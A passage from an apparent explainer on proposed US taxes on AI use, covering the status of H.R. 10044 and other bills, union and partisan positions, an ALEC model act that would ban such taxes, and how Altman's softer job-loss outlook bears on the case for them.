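None of these bills has become law. H.R. 10044 went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, and PRIA lists no votes on it. It has the support of two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, whose members do many of the jobs it would fund. But its four sponsors are all Democrats. Neither Sanders's bill nor Kelly's had a cosponsor in late September, so Democrats haven't agreed on a plan.

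Republicans are divided, though most are wary. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who helps lead the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that a tax would slow American AI and push development elsewhere, including to China. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who often criticizes technology companies, said the effort to tax them was "not bad."

Some opponents would ban such taxes altogether. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* comes from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. It is much like the model bill described earlier, and would also forbid different treatment of AI subscriptions. A state that passed it could stop its cities from taxing tokens, but could not stop Congress from doing so.

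The case for acting quickly also became a little weaker in late May, when Altman said that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. That hurts the case for Steyer's guarantee more than the case for H.R. 10044, whose tax rate would stay low if the layoffs never came. But H.R. 10044 will expire if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Casar would then have to introduce it again.
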